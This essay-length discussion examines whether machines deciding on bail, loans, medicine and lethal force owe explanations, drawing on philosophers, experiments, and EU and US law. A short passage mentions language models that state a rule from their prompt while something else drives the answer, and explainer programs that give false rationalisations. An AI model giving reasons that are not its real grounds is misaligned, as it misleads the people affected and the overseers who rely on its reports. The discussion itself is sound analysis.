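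The argument for the second premise uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation cites matter and its laws, a design explanation cites how the parts work together, and an intentional explanation cites beliefs and desires. An intentional explanation of why Mary stays at home on Saturday might be that she overspent last week and wants to save for a house. A physical explanation that described her neurons would be far longer and would not help anyone understand why she stayed in.

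They suggest that the machine's equivalent is a short list of the factors that counted and how much each one counted. A car insurer might tell a driver that her age and experience greatly lowered her predicted risk, that her night trips raised it, and that she would have got the cheapest price if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. They contrast this with a House of Lords committee's 2018 demand that a system with a substantial effect on someone's life be able to give "a full and satisfactory explanation", even if that delayed the use of neural networks.

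### What parity does to Arkin's argument

If Zerilli and colleagues are right, Arkin's second premise, that only the actual reasoning is sufficient, is too strong. No army has ever obtained a soldier's actual reasoning, and investigators decide whether a shooting was lawful without it. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* makes a legal version of this point, holding that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, because motivation "lives in the black box of the human mind".

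Arkin could reply that he set out to build robots that behave better than soldiers, so human practice was never his upper limit. Zerilli and colleagues partly allow for this, conceding that stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They did not extend this concession to explanation because, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. That claim was easier to make in 2019, before researchers could suppress a feature inside a language model and observe how its diagnosis changed.

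Parity also requires only that the two standards match. A court could achieve that by asking more of judges, for example by checking the sentences they hand down for patterns they don't mention. Zerilli and colleagues settle on the lower standard because, they argue, extra detail gets in the way of practical reasoning. That is true of detail about Mary's neurons, but less so for an investigator deciding whether a robot should go out again, who needs detail that other people would find tedious.

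Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that a machine could be no more opaque than a person and still be worrying, because people and machines are opaque in different ways. The difference becomes clear when they make mistakes. A defence lawyer who can't see into a judge's mind still knows that judges get tired, dislike insolence and read newspapers. Nobody has comparable experience of a network that mistakes a man for a gunman because of a faint pattern in the pixels.

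*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes a related argument about medicine. Human decisions are easier to understand when we know the social norms around them, whether or not the decision-maker states her reasons, and it is unclear why her own explanation should be better than one that other people find. This argument could extend to machines. If outsiders can adequately explain a doctor's decision, an explanation that an auditor finds by testing a network should also be good enough.

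### Do people ask more of machines?

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people demand too much of machines because they overestimate one another. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues reported in 2022 that participants in three experiments demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Emma Young (2022) explains that the researchers attribute this difference to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide.

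An experiment on job applications, *Rejected by an AI?*, separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of who decides. Respondents received a rejection from a person or from an AI, with or without an explanation, and rated how fair it was. The analysis covers 921 responses:

| Rejection came from | Rating | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Fairness of outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 0.32 |
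| Person | Fairness of outcome | 2.18 | 2.23 | 0.05 |
| AI | Fairness of process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| Person | Fairness of process | 2.12 | 2.32 | 0.20 |

An AI had to explain a rejection for respondents to rate the outcome as fair as when a person rejected someone without explanation. The differences were modest, at about half a standard deviation between an AI that explained and one that didn't, and even the best ratings were low, presumably because people dislike being rejected.

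Manners may partly explain the stricter standard. Penn State describes an experiment with an online dating system in which users' need for an explanation depended on what they had expected. Joseph Walther, a communication researcher on the team, observed that asking people why they did something is intrusive and potentially awkward, but that people seem unafraid to ask a machine. If he is right, people may want reasons from one another just as much but be too polite to ask.

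Surveys about machines alone can't show whether people hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold each other. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, 76.6 per cent of 500 participants were uncomfortable with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time but could not describe why it had made a diagnosis. At 98 per cent accuracy, 57.8 per cent were still uncomfortable. The same participants might be just as uneasy about a psychiatrist who could not describe the reasons for a diagnosis.

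Attitudes to AI also depend on what people compare it with. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, people view AI more favourably after thinking about the faults of human decisions. The parity argument begins with those same faults. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but a listener who finds it convincing should allow for the effect of hearing about those faults first.

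People who use machines to judge others may want fewer explanations than the people being judged. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports a lending experiment in which some participants' pay was tied to the lender's interests. When the experiment drew attention to fairness audits, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the AI's explanations than participants with neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so the participants were apparently avoiding evidence of discrimination and not just extra reading. A regulator who based the standard on what lenders ask for would set it too low.

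### Looking beneath the reasons

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard for machines and people in 2022. One of their examples is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A flight-control program relied heavily on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. The sensor failed, and the program pushed the nose down. In Dennett's intentional terms, the program "believed" that the aircraft was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That explanation is accurate, but it omits that one broken sensor could crash the aircraft, which an engineer needs to know to prevent the next crash.

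The program did not learn its behaviour from data, so the crash is no evidence about neural networks in particular. Air accident investigators also look beyond a pilot's reasons to fatigue, training and the layout of the cockpit. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people sometimes need explanations that go beyond a person's reasons. For instance, if a neurological disorder makes a patient swear involuntarily, nobody would explain her swearing by saying that she wants to insult people.

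One argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is based on feasibility and responsibility. Decisions that matter should be as transparent as is reasonably practical, and a program is much easier to inspect and alter than a brain. People also choose how a program works, so they are more responsible for its decisions than for another person's. This argument is persuasive. For example, if an army can find out why its robot fires on unarmed men, its inability to do the same with soldiers is a poor reason not to.

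Their other argument concerns networks whose intermediate features have no counterpart in beliefs. Imagine an image classifier that decides whether a picture contains a dog partly by calculating

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this product. A second program might translate it roughly as "has four legs", but nobody could check that the translation was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such a network only a design explanation remains.

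Researchers have since used attribution graphs to label some intermediate features, but much of what a network does is still unlabelled. People can't list the features by which they recognise a dog either, so the argument weakens the assumption that a machine can always supply reasons more than it weakens the claim that people and machines are alike.

### The institutions around a decision

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objected in 2021 that those who defend the same standard for people and machines compare one mind with one network, when judges and loan officers work inside institutions. He calls this an atomistic bias. He starts from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise power over citizens must be able to justify its use with reasons that people of different religions and philosophies could accept. Maclure concludes that any organisation that automates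 decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have a legal duty to show that it can explain and justify those decisions.

Institutions can make up for an individual's opacity, as they do with legal advice. As *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* points out, clients often follow a solicitor's advice without hearing all the reasoning behind it. But the solicitor works under professional rules, answers for her competence and must be prepared to justify the advice if asked.

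Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that rights of appeal are narrow and that groups can be too easily satisfied. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people more readily let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier when she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". But in the same experiment, the empty reason made no difference when the stranger had a lot to copy. Parole boards and appeal courts deal with large requests, so the experiment is poor evidence that they would accept empty reasons.

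Machines can also operate within institutions. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog argues that public agencies should keep the existing human standard of explanation when they use AI. The agency would remain fully responsible for the decision, and a citizen could question it in ordinary language. Maclure himself thinks social and institutional remedies for opacity are often more trustworthy than technical ones. His objection therefore counts against a machine only where the institution around it is weaker than the one around a person.

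The explanation a citizen gets may well be weaker when an official has to answer for a network's decision. If all the official has is the network's output and a file, he may pick out whatever in the file supports the output, and the citizen then gets a rationalisation from someone who did not make the decision.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that giving a reason for a decision affects the decisions a person makes afterwards. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. If she hires someone with even less experience the following week, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. Most people know this and make their later decisions fit the reasons they have given. On this view, a stated reason is regulative, because it commits the speaker to a way of acting as well as describing why she acted. Even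 if the recruiter's reason was false when she gave it, it can become true of her later decisions.

Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments, which others had used as evidence for parity. In these follow-ups, the reasons people invented shaped what they later thought. When people chose again between the same two photographs, they tended to pick the face they had been tricked into defending. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people who had accepted a reversed answer about a political policy still leaned towards it a week later, especially if they had argued for it.

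The explanation a person gives can influence their later decisions. This isn't true of the kind of system Peters has in mind, in which a separate program such as LIME explains an opaque network. Suppose the program says that a network predicted reoffending because of a prisoner's age, when it actually relied on ethnicity. The explanation can't influence the network, so it will stay false unless a programmer intervenes. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, mention the common criticism that such programs only rationalise. Peters adds that they may win trust they don't deserve, because people have learned to expect that whoever gives a reason will try to act on it.

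But regulative reasons do not help the first applicant, whose rejection still rests on something the recruiter did not mention. They can also make matters worse by turning a prejudice, such as the loan officer's dislike of an accent, into a consistent policy. Because people are rarely accused of inconsistency, Peters infers that they mostly keep to their stated reasons. This is weak evidence in hiring, where rejected applicants seldom see one another's files, so a recruiter could contradict herself for years without anyone noticing.

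### Could a language model be held to its reasons?

A language model differs from Peters's example because a single network writes both the decision and the reason. Everything the model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Suppose it refuses a mortgage because the applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of her income, and then assesses a second applicant in the same conversation. Its earlier reason is still in the input and can influence the new decision. A bank could measure this influence by submitting the second application with and without the first exchange.

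In a new conversation the earlier reason is gone, and the model may approve someone with the same debts. Its developers or the bank could try to carry the commitment over in two ways:

- The bank could store each reason the model gives and add the relevant ones to later prompts, much as a court consults precedents.
- Engineers could train the model so that its decisions come to match its stated reasons. Plunkett and colleagues did the reverse when they trained models to give reports that matched their decisions.

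Neither method guarantees that the model will comply. The experiments with planted hints suggest that a model can repeat a rule from its prompt while something else determines its answer. The bank would need a separate program to compare each new decision with the stored reasons and flag any approved applicant with debts above 40 per cent. The bank would also have to delete bad reasons, or one foolish refusal could lead to thousands more.

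With these arrangements, the reasons a model gives could shape its later conduct. But the recruiter keeps to her reason partly because she cares what her colleagues think, whereas the model does so only as far as its training, its prompt and the bank's checks make it. The commitment is therefore the bank's. An applicant may not mind who keeps it as long as somebody does, but she should know that without such arrangements the reason she reads doesn't bind anyone.

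### Scale and reruns

A recruiter may decide on a few hundred people a year, while a single model can decide on millions. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this difference in scale justifies a special standard for machines. They say that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country, and that greater reach just means higher stakes, which call for more transparency from people and machines alike.

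Unlike a supreme court, which publishes the rules it lays down, a model that decides millions of cases may apply a rule that nobody has stated. Lenders that use the same model also make the same errors. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all five refuse a particular creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model and send it the same file, the chance is 1 in 10, because applying to another lender no longer protects her from the error.

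Scale favours a stricter standard for machines, but the possibility of rerunning a model favours a more relaxed standard for the model's account of itself. Investigators have to rely on a person's testimony because they can't put her back in the same situation with one fact changed and no memory of the first time. They can do this with a model, so they don't need to trust its account. But a test that takes little effort is also easy to require, and by Günther and Kasirzadeh's principle of feasibility, an organisation that can run one ought to. It is therefore sensible to relax the demands on the model's own account while requiring more testing from the people who can do it.

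### The same false reason for refusing bail

Suppose a judge refuses bail to Daniel, who is charged with burglary, and says that he missed a court date two years ago and might not turn up for his trial. In another court, a language model refuses bail on an identical file and gives the same reason. The missed date is real and is a legitimate consideration. But in both cases, Daniel would have been granted bail if his address had not been in a district with a bad reputation.

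Daniel's lawyer can confirm the missed date from the court records, but that only makes the false reason more credible. To find out whether the missed date decided the matter, she would have to study the judge's other cases. Suppose that last year the judge heard 40 defendants with one missed date, and refused bail to 7 of the 12 from Daniel's district and 8 of the 28 from elsewhere. The difference is grounds for suspicion, but if address played no part and the cases were otherwise alike, seven or more of the 15 refusals would still fall in that district by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The judge could sincerely deny any bias, and these figures would not disprove the denial.

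The lawyer's expert can test the model in an afternoon. The expert deletes the missed date and runs the file again, several times in case the answers vary, and the model still refuses bail. The expert then restores the date and changes the address, and the model grants bail. This is strong evidence that the stated reason was false. The test requires access to the exact version of the model that the court used. If the company that sells it refuses access, citing commercial secrecy, the lawyer knows less about the model than about the judge, whose decisions are at least on record.

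An appeal court could correct either refusal for Daniel without anyone learning about the address, by holding that one missed date is too little to keep a young man in jail. The judge may also partly correct herself, because Daniel's lawyer can come back next month with a client from the same district who has never missed a hearing and remind her of the reason she gave. The lawyer can't do this with a model that stores no reasons, unless allowed to put its earlier reason in the file.

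Engineers can remove the address and retrain the model, though Daniel's school or the police station that arrested him may reveal much the same information. They can then run thousands of old files through the model to see whether defendants from the district still do worse. A successful correction reaches every court that uses the model, but the fault affects all of those courts until then. If the model handles 200,000 cases a year and the address changes the outcome in 1 per cent of them, 2,000 people are affected each year.

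A judge who knowingly gave a false reason could face discipline or lose her post. If she believed the reason, she did not lie, and her superiors can reasonably do no more than warn her and watch her later decisions. No penalty would mean anything to the model. Zerilli and colleagues don't see this as a gap, since penalties exist to counter bad motives and a machine has none. But the company that sold the model wanted the contract, and the officials who bought it may have wanted to save money on hearings. Unless someone has to take responsibility for the model, as Arkin's operator does for a mission, the company and the officials can blame each other for the 2,000 refusals.

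## Whether a justification is owed

The company that sold the bail model and the officials who bought it may each refer Daniel to the other for an answer. They could also ask why they owe him one. Arkin's first premise, that somebody must be able to justify a decision to kill after the event, assumes that a justification is owed without specifying who owes it.

### The machine or the people who use it

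In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by their relation to ethics. Some only affect people for good or ill, such as the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in Qatar's camel races. Others, such as autopilots, are implicit ethical agents, because their designers built safe behaviour into them. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons about them. Following Moor, Dennis and Fisher require such a machine to be able to justify its choices. They add that people may put up with a satnav that picks odd routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy.

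Moor requires an explicit ethical agent to be able to justify its decisions. A bank's network that cannot justify its refusals is therefore not an explicit ethical agent, but that doesn't settle whether the bank may use it. The network also cannot owe anyone a justification, because it cannot be held responsible for failing to give one. A language model can write reasons for refusing a mortgage, but if the reasons are bad, the applicant's complaint is against the bank that relied on them.

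Bechtel (1996), in *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, compares the people who build a neural network to parents. We do not blame parents who raised their children as well as they could for what those children do as adults, and he thinks we should not blame designers who took due precautions either. He was answering the philosopher Larry May, who had suggested comparing designers to a man who gets drunk. The man is responsible for what he does next, however unpredictable it is, because he chose to get drunk.

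Bechtel's argument is about blame rather than explanation, but it could leave nobody to satisfy Arkin's premise. When a grown woman commits a crime, the court questions her, not her mother. Bechtel could rely on this part of the comparison because he assumed that research would produce artificial agents with motives like ours, but nobody can yet call a mortgage network to account in that way.

Parents also don't assign their children to jobs, whereas a bank picks the network, its task and the number of applications it handles. The bank is more like an employer, who must answer for what her staff do at work even if she trained them well. People can owe an account without being to blame. A surgeon whose patient dies in a faultless operation still must tell the family what happened and why she thought it right to operate. So the "somebody" in Arkin's premise is best understood as whoever puts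 the machine to work.

### Planning and contesting

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a system called IMPACT to identify poor teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes up her question in *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) and compares the teachers to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state executes without telling him the charge.

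Vredenburgh borrows her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects a weighty interest under threat, that nothing else would protect the interest equally well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say when an institution makes its rules, adapting one's behaviour to the rules, and challenging mistakes or unfairness. She thinks it is weighty enough to ground a right only in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, whether those institutions use algorithms or clerks.

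One could object that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this small piece of information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. To contest the rejection, she needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

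The duty has two parts. Decision-makers must state their rules and justify them by giving the main reasons in their favour. They must also provide causal information about outcomes such as repayment, so that people can see what generally makes a borrower more likely to repay. Neither part requires them to reconstruct the individual decision, and Vredenburgh says that they usually don't need to explain their own motives.

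Her example is an Australian program, known as Robodebt, that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13, when she claimed benefits. The program would calculate that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight and send her a demand for money she did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing anything more about their own cases.

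This strongly supports Arkin's first premise, at least in civilian life, but not his second, that only the actual reasoning will do. Robodebt, however, used a rule that can be stated in one sentence. For a neural network, Vredenburgh would let the decision-maker use the complex model and explain it with a simpler one, which is open to Rudin's objection that stand-in models are sometimes wrong. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes will be hard to summarize accurately. She would forbid such a process if it imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, and people cannot learn how to satisfy it. For the rest, she proposes free access to experts, like the caseworkers whom welfare claimants in Indiana could telephone before the state automated its system and began sending notices that read "failure to cooperate".

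Vredenburgh's argument gives clearer support for explaining in advance how the robot generally behaves than for justifying a particular killing afterwards, because a person the robot has killed can no longer plan or contest anything. Civilians who live where it patrols still can, and they have an urgent interest in knowing what might make it treat them as fighters. A farmer who carries a long tool home at dusk, for example, would want to know whether to leave it in the field. An army could not publish every detail, because its enemies would exploit them. The published rules would also give the farmer false confidence if the network responds to something nobody has noticed, such as a style of jacket.

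Other arguments base the duty on something besides self-advocacy. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, appeal to trust and informed consent between companies and the people whose data they use. That might cover a bank's customers, but not the man a robot shoots, because he hasn't consented to anything. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues, as Taylor (2023) summarises him in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, that automated decisions intensify existing relations of power, and that those who authorise the power must be able to establish that officials are using it legitimately and with proper authority. On this view, citizens may demand an explanation even if nobody affected by the decisions complains.

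In war, though, the people who authorise the power and the people who suffer from it usually belong to different countries. A general could convince every voter at home that the army had used its robots properly without justifying a killing to the victim's family abroad. The family's claim to a justification is simpler and doesn't depend on a theory of institutions. Killing a person is wrong unless something makes it permissible, so whoever sends a robot to kill must be able to show what made that killing permissible. This is probably the best argument for Arkin's first premise. It doesn't extend to mortgages, because declining to lend isn't presumptively wrong, so a refused applicant has to rely on something like Vredenburgh's argument.

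### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a permissible killing can still be morally flawed because of the killer's reasons. They imagine a racist who longs to murder members of a certain ethnic group. He enlists because his country has a just cause for war against people of that ethnicity, and he kills only those he may permissibly kill. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but never sees harm to others as a reason not to act. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if a better-motivated soldier would have killed the same enemies. Purves and colleagues think that machines cannot act for reasons and are therefore in the same position as the sociopath.

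If they are right, Arkin's governor is in that position too. Like a decision tree, it can block an attack on a cemetery without being moved by anything about cemeteries or mourners. Their objection applies to any machine that kills, whether or not anyone can see how it works, so it gives an army no reason to prefer rules to a neural network.

The comparison with soldiers is also weaker than it looks. Part of our unease about the racist comes from suspecting that he will murder someone as soon as he can get away with it. The example rules this out, but the suspicion is hard to put aside. We are also uneasy because his victims die at the hands of someone who despises them, and a robot despises nobody. The people who send the robot do have reasons, and a commander who sends one to stop a sniper from firing into a hospital ward has a very good reason.

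Purves and colleagues could reply that a commander who doesn't know whom the robot will kill has no reason for killing that person in particular. This point is fair for a robot that hunts for targets over a wide area for hours, but weak for one sent after a single sniper. They also accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, so robots that killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do might still be worth using.

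### Aspirin, lithium and accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge opaque diagnostic systems by their tested accuracy and not by whether anyone can explain them. He used aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

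Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and certain drugs suppress those heartbeats, so it seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking one of two of these drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. A hospital that required a convincing mechanism but did not count deaths would have kept prescribing them.

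None of this conflicts with Arkin's first premise. A doctor who prescribes lithium lacks a causal explanation of how it works, but she can justify prescribing it because trials show that it prevents relapses and her patient has accepted the side effects. London's examples show that people can justify relying on a process they don't understand, which counts against Arkin's second premise.

They can do so only if they can check the results, which is harder for a bank than for a hospital. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, lends to 700 people and refuses 300. If 35 of the borrowers default, it knows that 5 per cent of its approvals were mistakes. But its records would be the same whether 20 or 200 of the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants the network rejects and accept the losses. A bank could afford to do that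 on a small scale, but a court would find it harder to defend releasing defendants at random to test its bail model.

Experiments can't settle the moral part of a decision. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, and a network picks the patient more likely to survive. Follow-up can show that the network predicts survival well, but not that survival should decide who gets the ventilator. A doctor who thinks a parent of small children should come first has no reason to change her mind because of the figures. Medicine involves many moral choices like this, including whether a treatment that adds three miserable months to a life counts as a success. London's argument applies only after people have settled what counts as success.

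One could test a network's moral verdicts against those of people with good judgment, as Anderson and Anderson did with five ethicists. But this measures agreement, which is only as valuable as the opinions used for comparison. A machine that matched the views of most respected Europeans in 1700 would have classified slavery as largely acceptable.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. It would allow opaque systems in other roles, even when the stakes are high, provided that people can still explain the decision. For example, a network could estimate each patient's chance of survival while doctors decide how much survival should count and defend that choice. This arrangement works well for the ventilator but less well for the armed robot if it has to act in seconds, because a person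 may not have time to make the judgment that needs defending.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Suppose a machine's moral verdicts had proved reliable. Would it matter if nobody could say why they were right? The philosopher Alison Hills examined the same question about human advisers in her 2009 article "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology". In one example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

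Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding. On Hills's account, this understanding includes the abilities to follow an explanation of why eating meat is wrong, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. If someone offers Eleanor an egg, she will have to telephone her friend again. Hills thinks understanding matters partly because people need it to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

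A judge who refuses bail because a reliable model recommended it is in Eleanor's position. She can tell Daniel that the model is usually right, which is some reason to follow it, but nothing in her answer is about him. If his lawyer points out that he now has a job, the judge can't tell whether this matters without running the model again.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Paulina Sliwa, who defended moral testimony in 2012, points out that asking for advice can be conscientious, for instance when someone suspects that self-interest is distorting her judgment. A judge who knows she is harsher when tired might do well to consult a model. But people usually choose a moral adviser because they have listened to her reasons over the years and found them sensible. They can choose a weather forecaster by counting correct forecasts and ignoring the reasons. Nobody can count correct moral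 verdicts this way, so a moral adviser that never gives reasons provides very little evidence of its reliability, and London's argument does not apply to moral advice.

Hills's argument therefore supports a demand for justifications, but not for reconstructions. If a model gives the judge a sound argument for refusing bail, and she grasps it well enough to apply it when Daniel gets a job, she has the understanding that Hills thinks Eleanor lacks. This holds whether or not that argument produced the model's verdict. But she has to assess the argument herself, because a model may be able to argue equally well for granting bail.

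### Other ways to protect people

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an automated decision, because the explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way of getting what they want from it. They also object to demanding explanations for automated decisions but not for comparable policies in social and natural science. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

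The mortgage applicant whom the bank refused because of a typing error in her recorded debt is a good test case. An audit of the bank's approval rates would not reveal one wrong digit in one file, and she is the person most likely to notice it. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that she needs only a copy of her data, in which she would find the error herself. That works for a file with ten entries, but if there are several hundred, an explanation that names her debt tells her where to look and costs the bank very little. How rare such cases are depends on how accurate banks' records are, which philosophers are not well placed to judge.

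Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by asking what explanations are for. People want them to judge whether decisions are fair, to pursue their own goals and to detect wider harm to society. She argues that these aims often call for reasons, which opaque systems can hardly supply, and proposes judging such systems by their outcomes instead. One of her examples is the formula that replaced British school examinations during the 2020 pandemic and lowered the grades of pupils from weaker schools. Although England's exam regulator published a long technical account of its formula on the day the results came out, the government abandoned the grades within a week because people could see who had lost out.

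But an outcome may be more or less defensible than it looks. People objected to the grades because they thought a pupil's result should depend on her own work and not on her school's past results, which is a claim about what could justify a grade. Judging systems by their outcomes reduces the need for causal explanations, but people still have to argue about what makes an outcome acceptable.

A recording device might also seem to avoid the problem. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would store what their sensors detect and the relevant parts of their internal state. Investigators could then work out how a robot caused an accident. The recorder from Lion Air Flight 610 showed that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees, which led investigators to the faulty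 one.

For a neural network, a recorder would be even more useful than it is for a pilot. If it stores every input and the army keeps a copy of the exact version of the network, investigators can rerun the network on the inputs from the fatal seconds as often as they like. Without the recording, they would have to guess the inputs. The army would have to keep old versions for years, because it may have replaced the network by the time an inquiry opens.

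The recorder would supply much of the evidence for a justification, including footage of a sniper at a window, but it could not supply the judgment that stopping him justified three bystanders' deaths. The same is true of a soldier's helmet camera, and courts that watch the footage still ask the soldier or his commander to defend the actions it shows.

### European law

The European Union's two main laws on automated decisions don't cover weapons, so neither applies to the armed robot. In civilian cases, Article 22 of the older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let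 the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The answer came from a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna asked what more the agency had to disclose.

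In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, even if the procedure is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

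That suggestion matters for neural networks because it describes a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can give without knowing what any weight in its network does. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of some other procedure. The agency also has to explain why the assessment that lost CK her contract differed from the score it sent her.

The ruling gives her less help in checking the answer. An expert in Vienna had recommended that the agency disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the calculation. The judges did not adopt these recommendations. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides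 how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with EU law.

All of this concerns causal explanation. CK may learn that her address lowered her score, but Article 15 does not oblige the agency to show that an address should affect it. The explanation is meant to help her contest the decision, but to do so she will need a standard from elsewhere, such as a law against discrimination.

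The word "solely" in Article 22 could let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the network recommends. An earlier judgment partly prevents this. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore can't avoid the rule by saying that the phone operator made the choice.

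Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in this respect. It applies when a person or organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, even if a human takes the final step. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, whoever used the system must explain its role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

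"Main elements" in Article 86 could mean the factors that produced the refusal or the grounds on which the bank would defend it. A loan officer who followed the network's score and then found a high debt ratio in the file might cite the ratio as a main element, giving the applicant a rationalisation. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls rights of this kind reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. This criticism has some force against Article 86 if officers may supply their own reasons, but less against the Court's reading of the GDPR, which a company can satisfy by changing an applicant's data and reporting the effect.

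Applicants may have to wait before they can rely on Article 86. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Credit scoring belongs to the first group. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant's lawyer could argue that it already applies. A bank would reply that the article covers only high-risk systems and that the high-risk classification has no effect until the postponed rules begin. The prudent assumption is that applicants can rely on the article only from December 2027.

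### American law

The United States has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires the lender to state the "principal reason(s)". The lender may not just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

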